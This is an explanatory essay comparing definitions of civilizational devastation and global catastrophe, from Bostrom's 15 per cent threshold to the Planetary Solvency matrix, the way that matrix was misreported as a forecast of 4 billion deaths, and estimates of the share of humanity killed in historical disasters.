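# Metrics and thresholds for defining civilizational devastation

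## Bostrom's urn of inventions and the 15 per cent definition

Civilizational devastation is a disaster that wrecks human civilization without necessarily ending the human species. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), defined it numerically as roughly the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a halving of world economic output for more than a decade. He needed numbers because he was asking whether some future invention might cause such a disaster by default, and whether that prospect could justify very drastic political measures, and both answers depend on how much harm counts as devastation.

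### The urn

Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. White balls are beneficial and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People have drawn a great many balls, most of them white, and the overall benefits have been large. World population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since he sees no sign that humanity has been especially careful about what it invents.

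The words "that invents it" narrow the idea considerably. European ships and weapons were ruinous for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, and Bostrom allows that one could call this a black-ball event for them, but the technology came from elsewhere. Easter Island is a closer case, if Jared Diamond is right that the islanders cut down their own forests and then suffered environmental collapse. But that affected only one local population, and Bostrom finds no invention so far that counts as a black ball for humanity. He uses "technology" broadly, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as well as machines.

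Bostrom's main illustration changes the history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because an inventive physics student would eventually have worked it out. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, and governments ban glass, seize batteries and put everyone under strict surveillance. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too broken to build more. Because bombs are in fact hard to make, Bostrom classes the real invention as a gray ball.

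The urn is a rough model, and Bostrom points out some of its faults. In it, the colour of each ball is a complete surprise, whereas inventors often have some idea of where their work is heading. He suggests imagining that the balls have textures that correlate with their colours, that elastic bands tie some of them together, and that a crowd of prospectors is reaching in at once. Even with these changes, someone has to decide how dark a ball must be before it counts as black, because harm comes in degrees.

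### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is, informally, the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

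That condition is his description of the present world order, and it has three features:

- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemns.
- Global governance is limited. No reliable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
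- Motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Anarchy in this sense exists among individuals as well as among states. Governments everywhere try to prevent murder, for example, and murders still happen.

Bostrom sorts the ways in which a world could be vulnerable into four types:

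- In a Type-1 vulnerability ("easy nukes"), a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is extremely likely to devastate civilization with it.
- In a Type-2a vulnerability ("safe first strike"), powerful actors are able to cause devastation and have incentives to do so, as two nuclear powers would if whichever struck first could disarm the other.
- In a Type-2b vulnerability ("worse global warming"), a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastation.
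- In a Type-0 vulnerability ("surprising strangelets"), a technology carries a hidden danger, so that people devastate civilization by accident, for instance with a physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter.

Each type of vulnerability depends on the total damage, which need not come from a single act. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people must work for a year to build a weapon. If the weapon is one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, the world might not quite be vulnerable, since most cities would probably escape. If it is a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, the world clearly is vulnerable, and he expects civilization would probably fall within a few years. Weapons that destroy only one city each can still add up to a Type-1 vulnerability if they are so easy to make that hundreds of people would use them.

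The hypothesis is conditional, and Bostrom stresses that it does not imply that civilization is doomed. He regards its truth as an open question, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

### What counts as devastation

Bostrom notes that different interpretations of "devastation of civilization" yield different hypotheses. He stipulates that it means any destructive event "at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent" of humanity, or as a fall of more than 50 per cent in global GDP (the total value of what the world produces in a year) "lasting for more than a decade".

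Bostrom's definition covers any event that reaches either of two cutoffs, one for deaths and one for economic output. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity would count even if the economy recovered in three years, and so would a collapse that cut world output by 60 per cent for twelve years, even if hardly anyone died. Both cutoffs are well above the disasters Bostrom offers for comparison: the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Great Depression.

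The duration requirement applies only to output. A 60 per cent fall in output that lasted eight years would not be enough by itself. The definition sets no duration for deaths, presumably because they are permanent, but it also doesn't specify how quickly they must occur. Old age and ordinary disease will kill far more than 15 per cent of the people now alive within a few decades, and nobody would call that devastation. The word "event" presumably excludes these deaths, but Bostrom's own examples include a slowly overheating climate and hundreds of uncoordinated bombings, neither of which is an event in the everyday sense. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to decide which deaths to count together.

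The phrase "at least as bad as" makes the two numbers benchmarks, so a disaster of some other kind can qualify if it is as bad as either of them. For example, a war that killed 10 per cent of humanity and cut output by 40 per cent for thirty years would reach neither number, but most people would probably still judge it bad enough. A lasting worldwide tyranny might also qualify, even with few deaths and little lost output. These judgments need a scale for comparing deaths with lost income or lost freedom, and Bostrom does not supply one.

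Because an event needs to be as bad as only one benchmark, the effective threshold is whichever benchmark the evaluator thinks is less bad. Someone might think that a decade of halved output would be terrible, but much less bad than the death of more than a billion people. For that person, some events that kill well under 15 per cent of humanity are as bad as the output benchmark and therefore count as devastation. Killing 15 per cent of humanity is sufficient for devastation, but on this reading it is not necessary, even for events whose only harm is death.

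### Why the bar is below extinction

Bostrom names a stricter alternative, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis (x-VWH), under which some level of technology leads by default to an existential catastrophe. In an existential catastrophe, intelligent life originating on Earth either dies out or permanently loses most of the value its future could have held. Humanity may, however, recover from a global catastrophe, which is a disaster on a worldwide scale. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) counts wars and plagues among its historical precedents.

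Bostrom set the bar lower because of what he wanted to use the hypothesis for. The only general protection he sees against black balls is to leave the semi-anarchic default condition by building extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. To show how extreme this could be, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes suspicious ones to human officers, who can send a police unit or a drone. He estimates that if this cost about 140 dollars per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government that fell into the hands of a pernicious ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

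Bostrom asks whether the consequences of staying in the default condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to measures like these. An event could be that bad without ending humanity. He argues that even people who are deeply suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region, and that people who value national sovereignty could reasonably prefer a world government to something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. This argument supports some threshold short of extinction, but it does not by itself produce the 15 per cent figure. Bostrom does not conclude that the world should adopt the measures, and he explicitly leaves the overall balance of arguments unsettled.

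The VWH is easier to satisfy than the x-VWH because its threshold is lower. If the x-VWH is true, the VWH is too, since extinction kills everyone and the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects is presumably at least as bad as losing 15 per cent of the population. The VWH could be true without the x-VWH, for example if a pathogen reliably killed a quarter of humanity and the survivors then rebuilt.

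The two versions are easy to confuse. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, loosely introduces Bostrom's hypothesis as one about intelligent species that wipe themselves out. He then proposes a rough converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make it near-inevitable "that civilization will be extinguished", even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He does not intend an exact negation, and he thinks of the positions in between as a continuum. But if "devastation" has Bostrom's meaning, both hypotheses can be true, as they would be if the worst black ball were a pathogen that kills a quarter of humanity.

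The threshold for devastation also affects how technology compares with nature as a source of risk. In a note, Bostrom writes that technological vulnerabilities are plausibly a greater risk than natural ones, such as a barrage of meteors, but that the case is less clear-cut for civilizational devastation than for existential catastrophe. He does not explain why, but a likely reason is that natural disasters able to kill a large share of humanity are far more common than ones able to kill everybody. He also adds a large proviso, the "bleeding world hypothesis", that the world may already be losing value at a significant rate without any black ball. For instance, someone who cares a great deal about people alive today might think that the ongoing harm from ageing outweighs the technological risks.

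The choice of measure also affects how remedies are judged. Bostrom rejects a complete halt to technological development partly because it would do so much harm that it would itself amount to an existential catastrophe, a state of permanent stagnation. Yet a halt need not kill 15 per cent of humanity or halve its current output, so it would meet his definition of devastation, if at all, only through the words "at least as bad as".

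### The cutoff on probability

The hypothesis also requires devastation to be "extremely likely", a phrase Bostrom never quantifies. In his informal statement of the hypothesis he writes "almost certainly" instead, which suggests a probability well above one half. The choice of probability matters as much as the 15 per cent does. A technology with a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone has about twice the expected death toll of one with a 99 per cent chance of killing exactly 15 per cent of humanity (30 per cent of humanity against just under 15), but only the second would make the hypothesis true.

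The nuclear arms race shows how much the choice of probability cutoff can matter. Bostrom writes that the superpowers' arsenals peaked at 70,000 warheads in 1986, more than enough to devastate civilization. He also cites an estimate by Lundgren, based on records of near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, hold that the probability of nuclear war was always very low. If Lundgren is right, and if such a war would have reached either of Bostrom's benchmarks, then the arms race already fits the hypothesis with a cutoff of "more likely than not", but probably not with one of "extremely likely".

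The phrase also doesn't specify a time period. A constant 1 per cent chance of devastation per year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century and 95 per cent over three centuries, so even a modest annual risk makes devastation extremely likely if it lasts long enough. Bostrom allows for vulnerabilities that close again, for instance when somebody develops an affordable defence, and the total probability then depends on how long the vulnerability lasts.

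Nielsen observes that even if somebody invented a cheap technology that immediately wiped humanity out, this would not show that the outcome had been near-inevitable. He thinks people can still judge how plausible the hypothesis is from what they know about fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics, all of which were probably hard to foresee before anyone encountered them.

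## How other definitions of global catastrophe are built

Bostrom leaves some things open, such as how quickly the deaths must occur, and other authors have filled the same gaps in quite different ways. A usable definition of a global catastrophe needs five parts:

- a metric, which is the quantity of harm (deaths, for instance, or lost output);
- a denominator, which is the total against which the author compares the harm, such as world population;
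- a cutoff, at which an event enters the category;
- a time window, which limits how long the harm may take to build up or sets how long it must last;
- a cause, if the author counts only harm from certain sources.

Bostrom's definition has the first three parts for both deaths and output, but a time window only for output. It covers events with any cause. Technology appears only in his vulnerable world hypothesis, which uses the definition.

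The choice of metric can change which threats count as catastrophes. In 2026 a Lancet Commission, a research panel working with the medical journal, identified 17 "catastrophic" threats to health for the years 2025 to 2100. According to The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years* (2026), the list includes nuclear conflict alongside high blood pressure, obesity and smoking. Chronic conditions presumably made the list because the commission added up years of healthy life lost over 75 years, a measure that gives great weight to anything that shortens many lives.

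The commission also weighted harm by probability. It estimated that action to prevent nuclear conflict could avert 133 million deaths by 2100, which is under 2 per cent of the present world population, even though it considers nuclear conflict one of only two threats that could cause extinction. The same figure could result from a likely war of moderate size or an unlikely, enormous one. Most definitions of catastrophe therefore keep severity and probability separate.

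### Definitions in use

In their 2008 book, Bostrom and Cirkovic used the term "global catastrophic risk" loosely, without a sharp definition, for a risk that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. This wording covers harms that a death toll misses, but two people could easily disagree about whether an event that killed 1 per cent of humanity would qualify.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Climate Endgame* that climate researchers neglect worst cases, and note that "catastrophic climate change" had no conclusive definition. They reject the usual definition of existential risk as a basis for scientific work, because what counts as humanity's long-run potential depends on values that people have not agreed on. Instead they define two levels of risk by population loss. "Global decimation risk" is the probability of losing 10 per cent or more of the world's population,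 together with severe disruption of critical global systems such as food, within a given timeframe of "years or decades". "Global catastrophic risk" uses the same definition with a threshold of 25 per cent.

Bostrom's definition requires either of two harms, whereas Kemp and colleagues require two harms together. Kemp and colleagues also define a "global catastrophic risk" as the probability of those harms, a number between zero and one, but they don't say how high it must be to warrant concern.

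Kemp and colleagues admit that the percentages are "partly arbitrary". They intended 10 per cent to mark a loss with a precedent and 25 per cent to mark a loss without one. The precedent is presumably the Black Death, which may have killed about a tenth of the people then alive. They offer both figures as rules of thumb and add that illness and cultural and economic loss also need to be considered. The phrase "loss of 10 per cent of global population" could refer to deaths or to a net fall in population. If famines killed 12 per cent of humanity over thirty years while births more than replaced the dead, the death toll would pass the cutoff but the population would not have shrunk.

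Researchers on AI risk often use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller harms. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines it as serious and far-reaching harm, "such as several million fatalities" or major political and social upheaval worldwide, citing a 2023 review by Koessler and Schuett. Chin does not express the deaths as a share of the population or say how quickly they must occur. Several million people are about 0.05 per cent of humanity, so Bostrom's cutoff for deaths is about three hundred times higher. Because several million is only an example, Chin strictly sets no minimum.

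Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 per cent of the global population, is geographically widespread, and still allows for eventual recovery. The lower step in *Climate Endgame* uses the same percentage but counts deaths, which is a much stricter condition. Grey and Segerie's examples include mass unemployment that destabilises economies and AI-enabled surveillance of hundreds of millions of people, neither of which has to kill anyone. They also list the influenza pandemic of 1918, which they say killed 50 to 100 million people. That was roughly 3 to 6 per cent of the world at the time, so it fits their threshold only because they count everybody who was affected. The organisers of a large forecasting tournament also chose 10 per cent, but they counted deaths.

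Grey and Segerie require that recovery be possible, so they exclude human extinction from catastrophic risks and class it separately as an existential risk. Chin makes existential risks a subset of catastrophic ones, and Bostrom's phrase "at least as bad as" also includes them. Someone who adds up probabilities of "catastrophe" from several papers could therefore count extinction twice or leave it out.

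The last definitions in the table below come from *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), a report on climate and nature risks. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the professional body for British actuaries, published it with the University of Exeter. Actuaries assess risk for insurers and pension funds.

| Author and label | Metric | Denominator | Cutoff | Time window | Cause |
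|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: civilizational devastation | Deaths, or lost output | World population; world GDP | 15 per cent of people; a fall of over 50 per cent in GDP | None for deaths; over a decade for output | Any |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic: global catastrophe | Damage to human well-being | None | "Serious", on a global scale | None | Any |
| Kemp and colleagues: global decimation | Population lost, with severe disruption of critical systems | World population | 10 per cent | Years or decades | Any |
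| Kemp and colleagues: global catastrophe | The same | World population | 25 per cent | Years or decades | Any |
| Chin: catastrophic risk | Deaths, or disruption of the global order | None | For example, several million deaths | None | Any, but applied to AI |
| Grey and Segerie: catastrophic risk | People affected | World population | About 10 per cent | None, but recovery must be possible | Any, but applied to AI |
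| Trust and colleagues: catastrophic | Deaths and lost output, on separate scales | World population; GDP | 25 per cent of either | None | Applied to climate and nature |
| Trust and colleagues: extreme | The same | The same | 50 per cent of either | None | Applied to climate and nature |

Cutoffs for a "catastrophic" number of deaths range from several million to 2 billion, a factor of about five hundred. This range excludes AI laws and company policies, which set lower cutoffs.

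### The Planetary Solvency matrix

Trust and colleagues wanted governments to manage planetary risks the way regulators require insurers to manage financial risks. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a loss expected only once in 200 years. Applying this approach to the planet requires scales for the severity and likelihood of outcomes. The likelihood scale has six bands, from "extremely unlikely" (under 1 per cent) to "highly likely" (90 per cent or more). The severity scale has five levels, defined separately for the economy, human mortality, climate, nature and society.

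The cutoffs for three of the dimensions are as follows.

| Level | Loss of GDP | Deaths | Global warming by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 50 per cent or more | 50 per cent or more, over 4 billion | 3°C or more |
| Catastrophic | 25 per cent or more | 25 per cent or more, over 2 billion | 2°C or more |
| Decimation | 10 per cent or more, over $10 trillion a year | 10 per cent or more, over 800 million | Limited to 2°C |
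| Severe | 5 per cent or more, over $5 trillion a year | 5 per cent or more, over 400 million | Limited to 1.5°C after overshooting it |
| Limited | 1 per cent or more, over $1 trillion a year | 1 per cent or more, over 80 million | Below 1.5°C, with limited overshoot |

Nature and society have levels described only in words. For nature, these range from occasional food crises to the breakdown of several Earth systems, and for society, from ongoing economic and social stress to worldwide state failure and fragmentation.

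Trust and colleagues adapted the scheme from *Climate Endgame*, with much the same steps at 10 and 25 per cent. But they dropped the requirement that mass death and the disruption of critical systems occur together, and gave each kind of harm its own column. They also extended the scale downwards. A "limited" loss of life starts at 80 million deaths, which is within Grey and Segerie's range for the 1918 influenza. Trust and colleagues nevertheless rate mortality today as limited, based on disasters that kill tens of thousands, so in practice the bottom level covers everything below "severe".

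Stating a threshold as both a percentage and a head count causes a small problem later in the century, because the two can classify the same disaster differently. If world population passes 9 billion by 2050, half of it will be more than 4.5 billion, and a disaster that killed 4.2 billion people would be extreme by head count but only catastrophic by percentage.

The GDP column has a larger problem, because its baseline is unclear. One projection that Trust and colleagues discuss would leave world GDP roughly a third lower in 2100 than it would have been without climate change, while the economy went on growing. If output would otherwise have grown by 2 per cent a year for 75 years, it would have multiplied by about 4.4, and a third less than that is still almost three times today's output. This is a catastrophic loss on the matrix when measured against the world without climate change, but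 it isn't a loss at all when measured against the present, and it is very different from the fall in GDP that Bostrom had in mind.

### How a severity scale became a forecast

Many readers took the top row of the matrix as a single scenario. The Guardian wrote that at 3°C or more of heating by 2050 "there could be more than 4 billion deaths", along with fragmentation of societies worldwide (quoted in climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check*, 2026). A Korean news story based on the Guardian's, asiae.co.kr's *If This Continues, 4 Billion Will Die... 'Earth Bankruptcy' Scenario Emerges*, said the actuaries had "predicted" that 4 billion people could die. A newsletter writer changed "could" to "would" in *4 Billion Deaths* and assured readers that the source was trustworthy. Climate campaigners named their organisation 4 Billion Dead, and its home page, *There are no words*, shows the matrix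 beside the claim that the world is on track for 3°C by 2050.

The matrix in the IFoA's *Planetary Solvency* classes 3°C of warming by 2050 as extreme and, separately, 4 billion deaths as extreme. On its web page for the report, the institute explains that people should read each column on its own and not read across a row as a single scenario. It compares the matrix to a hospital triage scale, on which a very high temperature and a certain degree of organ failure might both be "critical" although neither need cause the other. The institute adds that 3°C would still not be safe.

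The report supports the institute, because Trust and colleagues evidently did not think that reaching a level in one column meant reaching it in all of them. They plotted the likely course of the climate, nature, society and the economy up to 2050, but not of mortality, because they found too little research on large-scale loss of life to assess it. Their ratings for the other dimensions fall in different rows. They judged catastrophic warming highly likely before 2050, but expected only severe to decimation-level harm to society, and rated that "possible to likely".

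For 3°C of warming by 2100, published estimates of GDP loss range from 2 per cent to 44 per cent, and some methods give as much as 63 per cent. On the matrix, these three losses count as limited, catastrophic and extreme, respectively. The warming is the same in each case, and the difference comes from the economists' models.

Still, the layout made the mistake easy. In risk analysis a hazard is a source of harm, and the climate column measures a hazard while the mortality column measures harm. Readers who see the two side by side will tend to assume that the author is connecting them. The society column makes this worse by mixing deaths with their causes. At the catastrophic level it lists mortality from "disease, malnutrition, thirst and conflict", and the Korean story gives almost exactly these as the ways in which 4 billion people would die, although they appear one row below the 4 billion.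 The report also contains a real projection that uses one of the numbers in the top row. Its lead author, Sandy Trust, says that it shows a 50 per cent contraction in GDP between 2070 and 2090 unless policy changes. The Guardian printed that claim directly before the one about deaths, so readers had little reason to suspect that the 4 billion was a cutoff and not a forecast like the 50 per cent.

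Economic collapse can also occur without mass death. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *I [don’t] see dead people*, who argues against campaigning on the claim that billions will die, cites the Great Depression. Between 1930 and 1933, mortality in the United States fell at almost all ages, and life expectancy rose by several years. One rich country's slump is weak evidence about what a worldwide halving of output would do, but it shows that the size of an economic loss doesn't determine the number of deaths.

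Calling 4 billion deaths "extreme" describes how severe that loss would be if it happened. A forecast would also need a probability and an account of how the warming leads to the deaths. Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold also measures only severity. It becomes part of a hypothesis when he adds that some level of technology would make devastation "extremely likely", which supplies both the probability and the causal link.

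### One event under each definition

Suppose that a disaster kills 12 per cent of humanity within two years, or about 960 million people out of 8 billion.

Chin would call the event catastrophic, since it kills a couple of hundred times as many people as his example. Grey and Segerie would too, provided that the deaths were spread widely enough and humanity could recover. Bostrom and Cirkovic would surely count it as serious damage on a global scale.

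Trust and colleagues would rate the mortality of a disaster on this scale as decimation, two steps below their top level, and would rate its economic effects separately. Kemp and colleagues would also call it decimation, but only if it severely disrupted critical systems such as the food supply. Almost any disaster this large would do so, though a disease that killed mainly the very old might leave farms and power grids largely working.

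Under Bostrom's definition, the event does not cause enough deaths to count as civilizational devastation on that basis alone. It would qualify if it also cut world output by more than half for over a decade, or if someone judged it as bad overall as either benchmark. Two years of mass death could well have that economic effect, so whether the event qualifies depends on what happens in the ten years after the deaths end.

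Changing the details of the disaster changes the classifications again. If all 960 million deaths occurred in one very large country, the disaster might not meet Grey and Segerie's condition on geographical spread, but the share of humanity killed would be the same under the other definitions. If the deaths were spread over sixty years, at 16 million a year, it is unclear whether they would fit Kemp and colleagues' "years or decades", and the disaster would be hard to call an event in Bostrom's sense. If the disaster killed 16 per cent of humanity in two years instead of 12 per cent, only Bostrom's classification would change, to the devastation of civilization. The toll would still be 9 percentage points below Kemp and colleagues' threshold for a global catastrophe.

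## Fraction of the world population killed

Raising the toll from 12 to 16 per cent of humanity was enough to turn a disaster into civilizational devastation under Bostrom's definition, so it matters how anyone would arrive at such a percentage. The natural method is to count excess deaths, which are the deaths beyond those that would have happened anyway, and to divide them by the number of people alive when the event began:

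*share killed = (deaths during the window − deaths expected without the event) ÷ world population at the start*

The window is the period over which deaths are counted. For COVID-19, Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023) gives about 27 million excess deaths between January 2020 and November 2023. About 7.8 billion people were alive at the start, so the pandemic killed roughly 0.35 per cent of humanity in just under four years.

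Subtracting ordinary deaths matters because they add up quickly. INED's *All countries*, a table that the French demographic institute compiles from United Nations projections, gives a world population of 8.3 billion in 2026 and a death rate of 7.7 per thousand a year. That is about 64 million deaths a year. At that rate, deaths would equal 15 per cent of today's population in less than twenty years.

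Nobody can observe how many people would have died without the event, so researchers estimate it from other years. NEJM Clinician summarises a study that compared death rates during the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 with rates in the years on either side, using registration data from 1915 to 1923, and found an average excess of 1.06 per cent across countries. But for countries at war, the baseline years 1915 to 1917 include war deaths, which make the pandemic look smaller unless the researchers correct for them. Estimates differ even for COVID-19, which has far better records. According to Our World in Data, the World Health Organization estimated 14.8 million excess deaths to the end of 2021, and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated 18.2 million.

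With 8.3 billion people alive, 10 per cent of humanity is about 0.83 billion deaths, 15 per cent is 1.25 billion and 25 per cent is 2.08 billion. Estimates of the world population differ slightly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a projection of 8.2 billion for July 2026, which lowers the 15 per cent cutoff by about 15 million deaths. That is as many people as the First World War killed on low estimates, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about how many people a disaster kills.

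### Disasters of the past

The table below applies the formula, as far as the evidence allows, to some of the worst disasters on record. The epidemic figures come mostly from Our World in Data. The figures for the Mongol conquests, the world wars and earlier world populations are rounded from ranges that general histories often give.

| Disaster | Deaths | World population at the start | Share killed |
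|---|---|---|---|
| Mongol conquests, 1206–1279 | 20 to 60 million | About 400 million | 5 to 15 per cent |
| Black Death, 1346–1353 (Europe only) | 35 to 50 million | About 400 million | 9 to 12.5 per cent |
| European arrival in the Americas, 1492–1600 | 9 to 90 million; Our World in Data uses 48 million | About 480 million | 2 to 17 per cent; 10 per cent on 48 million |
| First World War, 1914–1918 | 15 to 22 million | About 1.8 billion | 0.8 to 1.2 per cent |
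| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17.4 to 100 million | About 1.8 billion | 1 to 5.5 per cent |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 50 to 85 million | About 2.3 billion | 2.2 to 3.7 per cent |

None of the twentieth-century disasters reaches 10 per cent, even on the highest estimates. The three older ones might.

The Black Death probably killed more than 10 per cent of the world population. Recent historians think it killed 50 to 60 per cent of Europeans, or about 50 million people, although other estimates are nearer 40 per cent. It also struck Western Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, for which nobody has made a comprehensive estimate. If 50 million people died in Europe, 10 million deaths elsewhere would have brought the total to 15 per cent of humanity, which is Bostrom's cutoff. The plague may well have killed that many, but the records are too poor to confirm it.

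For the Americas, Our World in Data uses a population of about 54 million before Columbus and 5.6 million in 1600, a loss of about 90 per cent. The 48 million deaths were almost exactly 10 per cent of the world population. Scholars' estimates of the original population range from under 10 million to over 100 million, so the low and high figures in the table apply the same 90 per cent loss to populations of 10 and 100 million and adjust the world total to match.

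The range for the Mongol conquests is the least reliable in the table because it depends heavily on Chinese registers, which list far fewer households after the conquest than before. Some of the missing people had died, but others had fled or lived where officials had stopped counting.

The 48 million deaths in the Americas are also a net population reduction, the number of people alive at the beginning minus the number alive at the end, whereas the 27 million for COVID-19 are excess deaths. A net reduction includes children who were never born because their parents had died, and leaves out victims whom later births replaced. Over a century, it could be higher or lower than the number of excess deaths.

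Even over a short period, the estimated fraction killed can depend heavily on the method. Earlier estimates from death registers put Japan's toll in the 1918–19 influenza pandemic at 257,000 to 481,000, or 0.47 to 0.88 per cent of its people. *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra, 2013) instead used population counts for each prefecture and found a loss of about 2 million, or 3.6 to 3.7 per cent, which is at least four times the earlier estimates. Population counts can also reflect missing births, so deaths may not account for all of the difference.

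### The length of the window

An event that killed 15 per cent of humanity within five years would add about 30 deaths a year per thousand people to the present rate of 7.7, raising it nearly fivefold. Over ten years, the same toll would add 15 per thousand and roughly triple the death rate. Over a century, it would add only 1.5, for a total of 9.2. Europe's death rate is already 11.4, because so many Europeans are old. With a century-long window, a rise in mortality could therefore count as devastation even if the world's death rate stayed below Europe's current rate.

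The formula also works less well over long time windows. Over a hundred years, most of the victims may be people who were not yet born at the start and so are not counted in the denominator. If the population grows enough, the share killed could even exceed 100 per cent.

Among past disasters, the influenza pandemic is the least sensitive to the length of the window. According to *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza*, most of the deaths occurred within four months in the autumn of 1918, so windows of five years, ten years and a century all give about the same share. The Black Death lasted about six years in Europe. If its 50 million deaths were spread evenly, a five-year window would contain about 42 million, or a little over 10 per cent of humanity, and a ten-year window would contain them all. A century-long window would add the smaller outbreaks that followed, and might bring the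 European toll alone closer to 15 per cent of humanity.

The deaths in the Americas are a small share of the world population when counted over a short window. Spread evenly over 108 years, 48 million deaths are about 0.5 per cent of humanity in any five years and 0.9 per cent in any ten. The deaths came in waves, so the worst decade was worse than this, but probably no decade came near 10 per cent. The Mongol conquests give a similarly low figure, since even 60 million deaths spread over 73 years come to only about 2 per cent per decade.

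The conquest of the Americas would therefore reach about the level that Kemp and colleagues call global decimation if deaths are counted over a century, but would probably fall well below it in any ten-year window.

Choosing a window also means deciding what counts as one event. Our World in Data groups the diseases that reached the Americas together with war, conquest and slavery. *An illustrated history of the world's deadliest epidemics* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) lists epidemics with more than a million deaths and has separate entries for Mexico in 1520, 1545 to 1548 and 1576. Both groupings are reasonable, since the epidemics were distinct but had a common origin in European contact. The broad grouping makes more sense for Bostrom's purposes, because he asks what a technology does to a civilization, and ocean-going ships made all of these deaths possible.

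### The comparison with the world wars and influenza

In a note to his definition, Bostrom writes that 15 per cent of the present world population is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza, as a percentage of the people alive at the time. He gives no death tolls, but the claim implies that the three disasters together killed less than 7.5 per cent of humanity.

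The combined share depends mainly on the estimate used for influenza deaths. Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020) collects the main ones. A 2018 study by Spreeuwenberg and colleagues estimated 17.4 million deaths, and an earlier one by Patterson and Pyle estimated 24.7 to 39.3 million. Johnson and Mueller's *Updating the Accounts* (2002) estimated about 50 million and warned that the true toll might be as much as twice that. The combined shares below add each of these to the low and high estimates for the wars.

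| Influenza deaths | Influenza alone | With low estimates for both wars | With high estimates for both wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.4 million | 1.0 per cent | 4.0 per cent | 5.9 per cent |
| 50 million | 2.7 per cent | 5.7 per cent | 7.6 per cent |
| 100 million | 5.5 per cent | 8.5 per cent | 10.4 per cent |

If influenza killed 17.4 million people, the claim holds by a wide margin. If it killed 50 million, the claim holds with the low estimates of war deaths and narrowly fails with the high ones. If it killed 100 million, the claim fails with either set of estimates.

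The 100 million figure deserves less weight than the others because it is an allowance for error rather than a count. Johnson and Mueller suggested that the true pandemic toll could be twice their estimate, because many places did not register deaths, lost the records or misdiagnosed the disease. Some soldiers who died of influenza may appear in both the war and the influenza totals, which would make the combined shares slightly too high. So Bostrom's claim is probably true, but by a much smaller margin than "more than double" suggests. On any of these estimates, 15 per cent is still more than the combined share killed in all three disasters.

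Bostrom adds that the gap is even bigger in absolute numbers. This is true even with the highest estimates for the three disasters, which total about 207 million deaths. Fifteen per cent of the people alive now is about six times that number.

A more common comparison, that the influenza killed more people than both world wars combined, is less reliable. Chandra makes it in passing, putting influenza deaths at 25 to 100 million. The low estimates in the table give at least 65 million deaths for the two wars, so only the upper part of Chandra's range could exceed them.

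### The case for counting deaths

Despite problems with old records, deaths are easier to count than most other harms, because people agree more readily on whether someone has died than on whether a society has collapsed or how unhappy its members are. Historians can estimate death tolls from tax registers, parish books, archaeological remains and the area of land under cultivation, even for societies that kept no statistics.

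The share killed also allows comparisons between different centuries. Fifty million people were about an eighth of humanity in 1346 and under 3 per cent in 1918, and are 0.6 per cent today. If the aim is to judge whether a civilization could keep working, the share is more informative than the number, because after the same number of deaths, a larger world has more survivors to run its farms, hospitals and governments. Someone who thinks that every death matters equally might prefer the number, and find it odd that the cutoff for devastation should rise from 60 million deaths in 1346 to 1.25 billion now because there are more people.

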